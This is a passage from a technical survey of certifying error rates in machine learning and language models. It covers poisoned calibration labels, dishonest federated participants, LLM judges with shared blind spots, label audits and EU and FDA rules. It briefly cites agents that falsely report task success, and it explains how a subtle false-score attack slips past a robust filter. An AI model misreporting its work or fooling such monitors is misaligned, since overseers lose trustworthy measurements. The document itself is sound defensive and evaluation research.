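A developer can use this to certify individual sets without a vote. If no label's score lies between ranks k−m and k+m of the recorded scores, then m changes cannot have affected the set. Splitting the data is more useful against poisoned training examples, because it is hard to calculate how much one example changes a neural network.

Yuxin Yang and four co-authors presented another voting method, the Ensemble Conformal Predictor (EnCP), at a security conference in 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, it splits the data and takes a vote to defend against a limited number of poisoned training or calibration examples. To guarantee coverage, any method of this kind has to account for the dependence between votes on the same input.

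### Dishonest participants

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, and they can also calibrate it together. For example, each hospital computes scores on its own patients and sends a summary to a central server, which estimates a common threshold. The server never sees the labels, so it cannot check them, and a dishonest hospital can report false scores without changing any labels.

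Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, consider three attacks on the calibration, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The dishonest participants report a score of 0 for every example, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets too small.
- They report a score of 1 for every example, which raises the threshold and makes the sets too large.
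- They add random noise to their scores.

Suppose ten hospitals with similar patients have 100 calibration examples each, and α is 10%. If one hospital reports only scores of 0, the threshold at rank 901 is the 801st of the 900 honest scores, and coverage falls to 88.9%. If it reports only scores of 1, the threshold is 1, and the prediction sets contain every label. A single hospital can therefore make the prediction sets useless, but it can lower coverage by only about one percentage point.

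For calibration, Lari and colleagues use Rob-FCP, a defence that Mintong Kang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each hospital sends a histogram of its scores, and the server measures the distance between each pair of histograms. For each hospital, the server then adds up the largest distances to the others. With ten hospitals and one assumed to be dishonest, it adds up the eight largest. The server discards the hospital with the largest total and computes the threshold from the rest.

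This requires giving the server the number of dishonest hospitals, or at least an upper limit. If neither is available, Lari and colleagues compare each histogram with the median histogram and discard those unusually far from it.

The filter easily finds a hospital that reports only zeros or ones. It is harder to detect a hospital that changes only the scores of its ten worst-fitting examples, to values that are common elsewhere. This lowers coverage to 89.0%, almost as far as reporting only zeros would, but changes the histogram for just a tenth of the examples, which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between hospitals. The filter is therefore most useful against attacks that make the sets too large. In their analysis of the filter, Lari and colleagues assume that dishonest histograms are sufficiently far from honest ones.

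The filter can also remove an honest hospital. A server configured for one dishonest participant discards the hospital with the most unusual scores even if all are honest. That hospital may have the most difficult cases, and the remaining data would then understate how often the model fails on such patients.

Rob-FCP assumes that training was secure. Lari and colleagues add protection during training by having each participant send only a random selection of the model's parameters in each round. If a dishonest participant adds random noise to what it sends, sending only a quarter of the parameters cuts the expected squared size of that noise by three quarters. A more accurate model gives honest participants more similar scores, which makes false scores easier to recognise.

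Sending fewer parameters reduces communication but can slow training. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's noise does not depend on which parameters the participant sends. Lari and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the selection could adapt to it.

The combined method was tested on synthetic data and two public datasets, one of superconducting materials and one for predicting the release years of songs. Coverage stayed close to the target under the attacks tested, including three kinds of attack on the training. These results support the method against those types of attacker, but it needs a separate test against a hospital that imitates honest scores.

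### Every proof needs a limit on the attack

The defences promise different things, and each of them takes the size of the attack as given.

| Defence | What the developer can rely on | Assumed limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank margin | Average coverage of at least 1−α; no set smaller than with clean labels | m changed, added or deleted examples | About m/n more coverage than necessary |
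| Zargarbashi and colleagues | The same | m changed labels | At most that of the rank margin, plus the time for the search |
| Scholten and Günnemann | Certified sets that an attacker cannot shrink, or cannot enlarge | r changed, added or deleted examples | At least 1/α − 1 examples per part; average coverage needs a corrected vote |
| Rob-FCP, as Lari and colleagues use it | Average coverage, if dishonest scores look different enough | Number of dishonest participants | May exclude honest participants with unusual data |

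A developer who needs a certified average error rate will usually do best with the rank margin, which takes one line of code and has the weakest assumptions. Certificates for individual sets are useful when a single decision matters, such as ruling out a malignant tumour, but they do not give the probability that a given set is right.

No calculation on the recorded labels, including a better way of choosing the threshold, can replace an assumed limit on the number of changes. Once m reaches n+1−k, the recorded scores are compatible with a clean threshold at the highest possible score, so the only set certain to be large enough contains every label.

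The limit also has to include accidental mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong by accident and an attacker may have changed another 30, the developer has to allow for 50, unless they have good evidence that the accidental mistakes do not hide errors. Hidden errors look like correct answers, so the evidence for m has to come from outside the recorded labels. For instance, someone the attacker cannot influence could check randomly chosen examples.

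Setting the limit too low has different consequences for each defence. With the rank margin, each change beyond the limit loses at most one rank. A developer with 1,000 examples and α = 10% who allows for 50 changes when there were 80 still has an expected coverage of at least 87.0%. With the vote, one change beyond the limit can remove a label from a certified set. In the federated case, every dishonest hospital beyond the assumed number can stay in the pool with all of its false scores. With ten hospitals, one that reports every score as 1 is enough to make the sets useless.

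## Can a language model's failure rate be certified with labels from another model?

Labels from a judge model can support a certificate if people also label some of the outputs, so that the developer can measure how often the judge is wrong and correct for it. Without this correction, the developer can certify a model that fails far more often than the limit allows. The correction works best for loose limits. For a limit such as 1%, a small human-labelled set contains too few failures to estimate how many the judge misses.

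### What the judge's record measures

Let r be the model's true failure rate. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of good outputs that it flags. Then

recorded failure rate = r × TPR + (1−r) × FPR.

This is the earlier formula for annotators who accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, in the notation of the literature on judges.

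Suppose a judge model flags half of all failures and no good outputs. A model that fails 8% of the time then has a recorded failure rate of 4%. With 2,000 outputs and 80 recorded failures, the exact binomial test gives an upper limit of about 4.8%, so the developer certifies a failure rate below 5% when the true rate is 8%. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes this false certificate more likely.

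The test with 299 outputs and no recorded failures has the same weakness. A model that fails 3% of the time has a 0.01% chance of passing if the marking is perfect. If the judge misses 70% of failures, the recorded failure rate is 0.9% and the chance of passing rises to 6.7%. Passing would then support only a bound of 3.3% instead of 1%, which is the test's exact bound of 0.997% divided by the judge's true positive rate of 0.3.

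False alarms cause the opposite problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a study of 21 automated evaluators at the education company MagicSchool, found that when real failures are rare, false alarms far outnumber them even at a false positive rate of 1%. One of its remedies is a panel of judges that stops at the first passing verdict, so an output fails only if every judge fails it. This reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. If three judges each catch 90% of failures independently, the panel catches about 73%.

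Several studies found that judges tend to miss failures. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One of the three did so five to twenty times as often, depending on the instructions. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing some answers, mostly ones that violated the standard, so a developer who drops these answers from the record removes mostly failures. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of its three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct.

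The judge can also flag a failure that the pipeline does not record. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. An exact binomial test on the gate's record would have certified a failure rate below 3%. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use its notes or scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The developer therefore has to measure the TPR of the whole pipeline, including the step that turns the judge's comments into a pass or a fail.

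### A test that allows for the judge's mistakes

If TPR and FPR are known, the developer can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

r = (recorded rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a certification test on the same relation. The following example uses a limit of α = 5%.

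1. People label a small random sample of the model's outputs, and the judge marks the same outputs. Suppose people find 40 failures and 1,000 good outputs, and the judge flags 32 of the failures and 20 of the good outputs. The estimated TPR is 80% and the estimated FPR is 2%.
2. The developer converts the limit into the recorded rate that a model exactly at the limit would have: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. Here α′ is 5.9%.
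3. The developer subtracts a margin for sampling error. For 95% confidence, the margin is

   1.645 × √(α′(1−α′)/N + α² · TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ + (1−α)² · FPR(1−FPR)/n₀),

   where N is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and good outputs in the human-labelled sample. With N = 10,000, the margin is 0.95 points.
4. The judge marks the N outputs. The model gets its certificate if the recorded failure rate is below α′ minus the margin, or 4.95%.

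A recorded rate of 4.95% corresponds to an estimated true rate of 3.8%. With the same normal approximation, the 1,040 human labels alone would support a certificate at an observed rate of up to 3.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels add nothing in this example.

### When the judge is worth using

Feng and colleagues prove that with many judge labels and a large human-labelled sample, their test is more likely to certify a good model than the human labels alone if and only if

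(TPR − FPR)² > [α² · TPR(1−TPR)/r + (1−α)² · FPR(1−FPR)/(1−r)] / (r(1−r)).

This condition is much harder to meet for strict limits. Take a judge that catches 90% of failures. If the limit is 25% and the model fails 20% of the time, the judge helps as long as its FPR is below about 11%. If the limit is 1% and the model fails 0.5% of the time, the FPR has to be below about 0.2%.

The experiments used much looser limits than most safety certificates would. The team certified small language models that classify online comments as toxic or hateful, using the Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive datasets, and certified the safety of answers by Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, on SafeRLHF. Each result came from 1,000 repetitions. The rate of false certificates stayed at or below about 5%. With a capable judge, the test was considerably more likely to certify a good model than a test using human labels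 alone. In simulations where the judge's TPR was 95%, raising its FPR from 5% to 50% removed this advantage.

In all these experiments, a judge with known error rates would have done much better than one whose rates had to be estimated. A developer can narrow this gap by assuming limits on the rates, such as a TPR of at least 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds such constraints into the estimation. But if the judge is worse than the assumed limits, the certificate may be false.

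### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two sets of labels without estimating TPR or FPR. Suppose the judge labels 7% of the large set as failures. On the human-labelled sample, the judge labels 8% as failures, while people label 6%. The judge overstates the rate by 2 percentage points on the sample, so PPI subtracts 2 points from 7% and estimates a failure rate of 5%. A refinement, PPI++, weights the judge's labels to reduce sampling error. If the judge is useless, the weight is near zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human labels.

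Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than the correction that uses TPR and FPR. The table applies their formulas and those of Feng and colleagues to a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels (25 of them failures) and 10,000 judge labels. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

| Method | Highest estimated failure rate that still earns a certificate |
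|---|---|
| Human labels only | 17.9% |
| Noisy but Valid | 18.8% |
| PPI | 19.8% |
| PPI++ | 20.3% |
| Judge with known TPR and FPR | 24.1% |

Feng and colleagues found the same order in most of their experiments, though some versions of PPI lost their advantage when the judge was very good. They prefer their own test because developers can use TPR and FPR to see what is wrong with a judge and to help choose a better one.

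PPI requires the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample of those under test, but makes no assumption about how the judge's mistakes arise. The correction with TPR and FPR can use human labels from elsewhere, including a set with a different share of failures, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both sets.

### Too few labelled failures

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of a false certificate to 5% plus a remainder of order 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with no stated constant. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. If people have found only three failures, 1/√n₁ is 0.58, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The paper lists rare failures and very small calibration sets among its limitations.

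The margin can also be too small when the sample has few failures. If the judge happens to flag all three failures, the estimated TPR is 100% and its term in the margin is zero, even though an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence shows only that the TPR is above 37%.

In one calculated example, the limit is 1%, there are 300 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and the judge flags half of all failures and no good outputs. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time should get a certificate at most 5% of the time, but the test grants one in nearly one run in five. Basic PPI grants one slightly more often, about 22% of the time, because that is how often the 300 human-labeled outputs contain no failure that the judge misses. In those runs the judge and human labels agree completely, so PPI makes no correction. An exact binomial test on the 300 human labels alone keeps the chance of certifying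 this model below 5%.

Exact bounds can fix this. False alarms only raise the recorded rate, so the true failure rate is at most the recorded rate divided by TPR. The developer can divide an exact upper limit on the recorded rate by an exact lower limit on TPR, each at 97.5% confidence. With 50 recorded failures among 10,000 outputs and the judge flagging all three known failures, the limit is about 2.3%. The 300 human labels alone would give 2.6%, so the judge lowers the limit only slightly.

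Feng and colleagues also report a false certificate from their hate-speech data. The classifier was wrong on 41% of comments, against a limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human-labelled comments, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's mistakes and 9 of its 17 correct results, which gave an estimated FPR of 53%. This put α′ at 67%, so the recorded rate of 44.7% passed. One such case is compatible with a 5% error rate, but the developer could have caught it because the recorded rate was below the estimated FPR, which made the corrected failure rate minus 17%.

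### When the human labels are wrong

Both PPI and the correction that uses TPR and FPR treat the human labels as correct. Suppose a model fails on 800 of 10,000 outputs and a perfect judge flags exactly those, but people overlook half of the failures. The 400 flags on failures that people missed then look like false alarms, and both methods reduce the judge's accurate figure of 8% to 4%. A judge that is more accurate than the human labellers cannot improve the certificate, because both methods count every disagreement as the judge's error.

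### When the judge's error rates change

Labelling outputs from every new model is expensive, so developers may want to estimate a judge's TPR and FPR once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether this is safe on exam-style questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table shows TPR − FPR for two judges, each marking answers from two models. The difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that does no better than chance.

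| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. The Gemma judge might have favoured a model from its own family, but that would not explain the Mistral judge's difficulty. When Fiedler reused one model's error rates for the other in biology, one comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

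Reusing a judge's error rates from an old model can produce a false certificate in the same way. Suppose the judge had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% on the old model. A 10% limit on the true failure rate then becomes a 12.5% limit on the recorded rate. If the judge's TPR is only 50% on the new model and its FPR is still 5%, a new model that fails 16% of the time has a recorded rate of 12.2%, so it passes if there are enough labels to make the margin small.

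PPI avoids this mistake by requiring human labels for each model. But neither method protects a developer whose users later send kinds of prompts that weren't in the test.

### Shared blind spots

A judge model is most likely to miss a failure if it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

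Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. If the judge also gets half of a model's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those, it marks 30% of the model's failures as correct. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models because the judge marked correct answers as wrong.

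In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions. If its true failure rate on the free-text version was also about 59%, the judge, which marked only 29% of the answers as wrong, caught at most half of the failures.

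More recent studies suggest that better judges, or more of them, will not solve the problem:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes.
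- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these may reflect disagreement among the human raters, which the data could not separate from shared blind spots.

Some failures are also hard for any current judge to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. It measured the probability that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 50%. On one benchmark, no combination of five judges and several prompts exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification.

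The corrections can still be valid when the judge and the tested model share blind spots, provided that people label a random sample of the tested model's own outputs. The failures that the judge misses then lower its measured TPR, and both methods account for this. The measured TPR may be too high if it comes from other failures, such as those of an older model or examples that the developer wrote to test the judge. The judge may catch nearly all of these and still miss the mistakes it shares with the tested model. Using the judge to choose between versions of the model causes the same problem, since it favours versions whose failures the judge overlooks.

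### Judges that abstain

A judge can also decline to mark outputs it is uncertain about, as in Badshah and colleagues' SCOPE method. SCOPE averages the judge's preferences over both orders of the two answers and treats an average close to an even split as uncertain. It sets the highest uncertainty cut-off at which the number of accepted verdicts that conflict with human preferences is at least 1 below α times the total number accepted. With α = 10%, SCOPE needs at least ten accepted verdicts if none is wrong, and ten more for each wrong one. At this α, the judges gave a verdict on between 25% and 98% of comparisons.

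*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the idea to factual answers. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and marks the answer again, then abstains if it is still uncertain. Exact binomial bounds on the calibration set determine the cut-offs for searching and abstaining. The proof covers a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, but the method chooses from many pairs, so a strict guarantee needs the more conservative version that corrects for this choice. In some experiments, another language model supplied the calibration labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the guarantee limits disagreement with that model.

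Both methods limit the share of wrong verdicts, not the failure rate of the model under test. Suppose a judge marks 80% of outputs and records failures in 1% of them, and at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong. Up to 6% of the marked outputs may then be failures. The other 20% of outputs could all be failures too, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 24.8%. If people mark those outputs and find failures in 5% of them, the limit falls to 5.8%, apart from sampling error. The judge is likely to abstain on the outputs that are hardest to mark, so the developer still needs people for the most expensive part of the work.

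## How many trusted labels and which checks does a certification process need?

A developer who rechecks 299 randomly chosen calibration labels and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes 2,995 checks with no mistakes, which is more labels than many calibration sets contain. When the error target is strict, calibrating on only the checked labels is often better.

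### What a clean sample of checks proves

The calculation is the exact binomial test applied to labels instead of outputs. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, c random checks find no errors with probability (1−ε)^c. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for ε gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/c on the share of wrong labels. If the checks find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/c, even if the developer corrects that label.

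This assumes that the checker notices every mistake. If the checker sees the recorded label and misses 30% of the wrong ones, the limit rises to 4.3/c, so showing that ε is below 0.1% takes about 4,280 checks. Repeating a failed audit with a new sample also weakens the evidence. If 1% of labels are wrong, a single audit of 299 labels has a 5% chance of finding no errors, but the chance that at least one of ten such audits finds none is 40%.

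To use the rank margin from the section on defences, a developer needs an upper limit on the number of wrong labels in the particular calibration set. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 258 misses all ten with a probability just under 5%. A developer who checks that many labels and finds no errors can therefore set the margin to allow for at most nine wrong labels. The table compares this approach with calibrating on the checked labels alone, for α = 10%. Brackets show the standard deviation across calibration sets, in percentage points.

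| Wrong labels to rule out, among 1,000 | Checks needed, all clean | Coverage with the rank margin, if every label is right | Coverage from the checked labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 57 | 94.9% (0.7) | 91.4% (3.7) |
| 10 or more | 258 | 90.9% (0.9) | 90.3% (1.8) |
| 5 or more | 450 | 90.4% (0.9) | 90.0% (1.4) |
| 2 or more | 777 | 90.1% (0.9) | 90.1% (1.1) |
| 1 or more | 950 | 90.0% (0.9) | 90.0% (1.0) |

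At this loose target, the unchecked labels are useful. With 258 checks, they halve the variation in coverage but make the prediction sets slightly larger.

At α = 1%, the same 258 checks are barely enough for the rank margin, which then sets the threshold at the highest of the 1,000 scores. Expected coverage is 99.9% if every label is right. Calibrating on only the 258 checked labels gives expected coverage of 99.2%, produces smaller prediction sets, and requires no assumptions about the other 742 labels.

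The correction α′ = α − ε requires evidence that ε is below α, which takes more than 3/α random label checks with no errors found. Calibrating on trusted labels alone takes only 1/α − 1 of them to get a finite threshold. Checked labels are trusted labels, so a developer with enough checks to justify the correction also has enough trusted labels to calibrate without it.

Adding a very large number of unchecked labels raises the target error rate only a little. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labels, has checked 3,000 of them without finding a mistake, and wants 95% confidence that the threshold's true error rate is at most 1%. If the developer calibrates on only the 3,000 checked labels, they have to aim for an average error rate of 0.70%. Using all 100,000 labels, with half of the 5% risk set aside for the audit, raises that target to 0.82%.

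### Why hidden errors cost more to find

Mistakes that make a certificate too cautious take few checks to find. They are false errors, so their recorded labels score above the threshold, where only 99 scores lie with 10,000 examples and α = 1%. Correcting a wrong label usually lowers its score, which moves the threshold down and brings another label above it, so the developer needs roughly one extra check for each mistake found.

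Hidden errors are among the other 9,901 labels, where the model's score does not help to find them, so the developer has to sample at random. If c checks among these labels find nothing, hidden errors make up at most about 3(1−α)/c of all examples. By the count of hidden and false errors, the true error rate in a large calibration set is then at most

α + 3(1−α)/c.

Ruling out a true error rate above twice the target α takes about 3/α clean checks, which is 300 at α = 1% and 3,000 at α = 0.1%.

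A developer who can make only 300 checks has to choose between removing false errors and limiting hidden ones. Using all 300 on the highest scores removes nearly every false error but gives no limit on hidden ones. If 99 go to the highest scores and 201 to a random sample of the rest, the true error rate is at most 2.5%, provided the sample is clean. Using all 300 on the random sample lowers that limit to 2.0% but leaves most false errors in place.

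A deliberate attack is harder to rule out in a small set. With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, an attacker has to change 100 labels to double the error rate, and 201 random checks would miss all of them 13% of the time. With 100 examples, the attacker has to change only one label, and the developer would have to check 95 labels for a 95% chance of finding it.

Information other than the model's score can improve these odds. A developer might check more of the labels that come from a new contractor or that a second, unrelated model disputes. The estimated noise rate stays unbiased if every label has a known, nonzero chance of being checked and the developer weights each mistake by the inverse of that chance. If the plan never samples a trusted senior doctor's labels, it provides no evidence about that doctor's mistakes.

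### Fifty checks on the highest scores

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies how to use a small number of label checks in outlier detection. The calibration set should contain only normal examples, such as legitimate bank transactions, but it includes a few unnoticed outliers, such as frauds. The certified error rate is the rate of false alarms on normal inputs.

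The outliers usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 reference examples are outliers with the highest scores, a 2% limit on false alarms gives an actual rate of about 1%. The certificate holds, but the system misses more frauds, and a missed fraud may be a worse error than a false alarm.

The Label-Trim method has people check the highest-scoring reference examples and deletes only the confirmed outliers. The researchers compared it with alternatives on six image datasets, with a 1% limit on false alarms and at most 50 checks. In the table, detection is relative to no cleaning.

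| Method | False alarms, 1% outliers in the set | Detection | False alarms, 5% outliers in the set | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Calibrate on 50 checked examples only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Perfectly clean set | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

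Deleting examples without checking them caught the most outliers, but only because it exceeded the limit on false alarms. It removed as many examples as there were outliers in the set, and some of the examples it removed were normal ones with unusual scores.

With only the 50 checked examples for calibration, an alarm could never occur, because a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples. Bashari and colleagues therefore prefer to clean a large set selectively. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which the developer had at least 1/α − 1 trusted labels.

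The theorem applies if people check at most α(n + 1) examples, which is about the number that the error target allows above the threshold. If the remaining outliers also tend to score higher than normal examples, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of normal examples. On data from space shuttle sensors, false alarms stayed within the limit even when people checked more than α(n + 1) examples.

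The proviso matters for safety because outliers with low scores would lower the threshold and raise the false alarm rate, and checking the highest scores would miss them. Bashari and colleagues leave out such adversarial cases. Label-Trim recovers detections that an overly cautious threshold would miss, but it does not protect against someone who has planted easy, low-scoring examples.

### Cleaning by computer

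Other methods remove suspicious labels without any human checks. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, the March 2026 study that cut the noise in CIFAR-10H from 4.6% to below 0.9%, works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the data, including each example with a fixed probability.
2. For each subset, train a classifier on one part and measure its error on another, rotating the parts.
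3. For each example, average the error over all subsets that contain it. A wrong label raises this average slightly.
4. Find a cut-off between the lower and higher averages, and delete the worse half of the examples above it.
5. Repeat until the error on the retained examples stops falling.

The signal is weak. When each of 1,000 examples has a 40% chance of being included in a subset, adding a wrong label instead of a right one changes the subset's share of wrong labels by only about 0.15 percentage points. One demonstration used a million subsets.

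On CIFAR-10H, cleaning the labels gave smaller prediction sets than the noise correction by Sesia and colleagues when there were 500 or 3,500 calibration images, but larger ones when there were 6,500 or 9,500. In simulations with 10–30% of labels flipped at random, the cleaning method typically removed 85–95% of the wrong labels. It also removed between 3% and 14% of the correct ones.

Deleting examples during label cleaning can invalidate the guarantee by breaking exchangeability. If cleaning removes correctly labelled examples because a classifier finds them difficult, the calibration set will have a smaller share of difficult cases than the hospital where the system will be used.

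Suppose that cleaning discards a share d of the correct labels, that these are the ones that fit the model worst, and that no wrong labels remain. In a large dataset, the threshold then covers a share (1−α)(1−d) of clean examples, so the true error rate is

α + (1−α)d.

In the worst case, with d = 3%, a 10% target gives a true error rate of 12.7%, and a 1% target gives 4.0%. Coverage on CIFAR-10H stayed above its 90% target, so either the loss there was smaller than the worst case or the remaining noise made up for it. The study tests coverage after cleaning only by experiment and does not prove that it holds.

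A developer can limit the damage by correcting confirmed mistakes instead of deleting the examples, because mislabelled photographs are often difficult and future inputs will include difficult photographs too. Outlier detection is an exception, because a confirmed outlier does not belong in the reference set.

A safer approach is to choose the threshold with the cleaned labels and then certify it on a separate random sample of trusted labels. If the prediction sets contain the right label for all 299 trusted examples, the exact binomial test certifies an error rate below 1%, regardless of how the developer cleaned the other labels. However, even a system with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail this test about one time in four.

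### What the European rules cover

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Providers must also manage how they annotate, label and clean the data. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, clarifies that the aim of error-free data covers labels too. Neither Article 10 nor Recital 67 sets a maximum noise rate.

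The Act has no separate category for calibration data. Article 3 defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune settings that it does not learn in training. It defines testing data as data used to confirm the expected performance independently before release. A conformal threshold is a setting tuned outside training, so the labels used to set it fit best under validation data, while the labels for a binomial test of a finished system fit under testing data. On this reading, Article 10 covers both sets of labels.

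The clause on poisoning is narrower. Article 15, as it stood in April 2026, requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to "manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It does not mention validation or testing data, and a recital on cybersecurity also gives training data as its example. Article 15 also has a general requirement that systems resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's outputs or performance. A regulator could apply that requirement to calibration labels, but it is less clear that the requirement covers a contractor whom the developer has authorised to write them.

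Article 15 addresses one problem from the section on attacks by requiring developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement could apply to a system that recalibrates on its own decisions.

The documentation rules also require more detail about training labels than about validation and test labels. Annex IV, as it stood in May 2026, lists labelling procedures and cleaning methods under training data. For validation and testing data, it requires the main characteristics, test logs, and dated and signed reports. A provider could satisfy these requirements as written without explaining who labelled the calibration set.

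None of these requirements applies yet to high-risk systems. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed the dates, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard available for high-risk systems was on quality management, so developers have none that specifies how many labels to check.

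### Medical devices, aviation and the US taxonomy of attacks

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit when they seek to market a device with AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, lists data annotation, cleaning, the independence of data and the reference standard among the draft's topics. Manufacturers judge a device against the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the right answer, such as a biopsy or a panel of specialists.

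These topics are more relevant to certification than a clause on poisoned training data, because a poor reference standard distorts every error rate computed from it. But asking a manufacturer to describe the reference standard does not limit how often that standard may be wrong, and none of the topics is specific to calibration data.

The term "validation" can also cause confusion. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA uses it to mean confirming that a device meets its intended use, whereas the AI Act's "validation data" include data for tuning. A manufacturer who sells in both the US and the EU should state what each labelled set was used for.

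The draft is not binding. An FDA agenda listed it among the documents to finalise, and Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (October 2026) that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Aviation has its own EU safety regulation, which the Digital Omnibus also amended. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides data into training, validation and test sets, so a developer again has to decide where calibration labels belong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning places poisoning at the training stage. A security team that follows this classification could protect the training data thoroughly but leave the calibration labels open to anyone on the project.

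### Safeguards for the labelling process

People who write or check calibration labels should not see the model's output, because seeing it may lead them to accept some of its wrong answers. Checkers should not see the recorded label either. If the developer mixes the checkers' cases into ordinary labelling work, the checkers will not know which ones belong to the audit.

Two annotators who work independently can reduce mistakes much further than one careful annotator. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of pass-or-fail decisions. They disagree on 9.5% of cases, which a third person settles, and both are wrong on only 0.25%. The benefit is smaller when both find the same cases difficult. If a further 1% of cases are so misleading that each annotator has a 50% chance of error, both will be wrong on another 0.25% of cases. Random checks will therefore find fewer mistakes after double labelling, but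 they are still needed.

The developer should record where each label came from, including who wrote it, when, with which tools, and who changed it later. Mistakes often come in groups. In drug screening, for example, Yu and colleagues point out that a whole plate or batch of measurements can be off. If an audit finds one wrong label, the records show which others to check next. They also help justify the number of labels assumed to be altered. If the least trusted contractor wrote 40 of 1,000 labels and could not change any others, that contractor could have altered at most 40.

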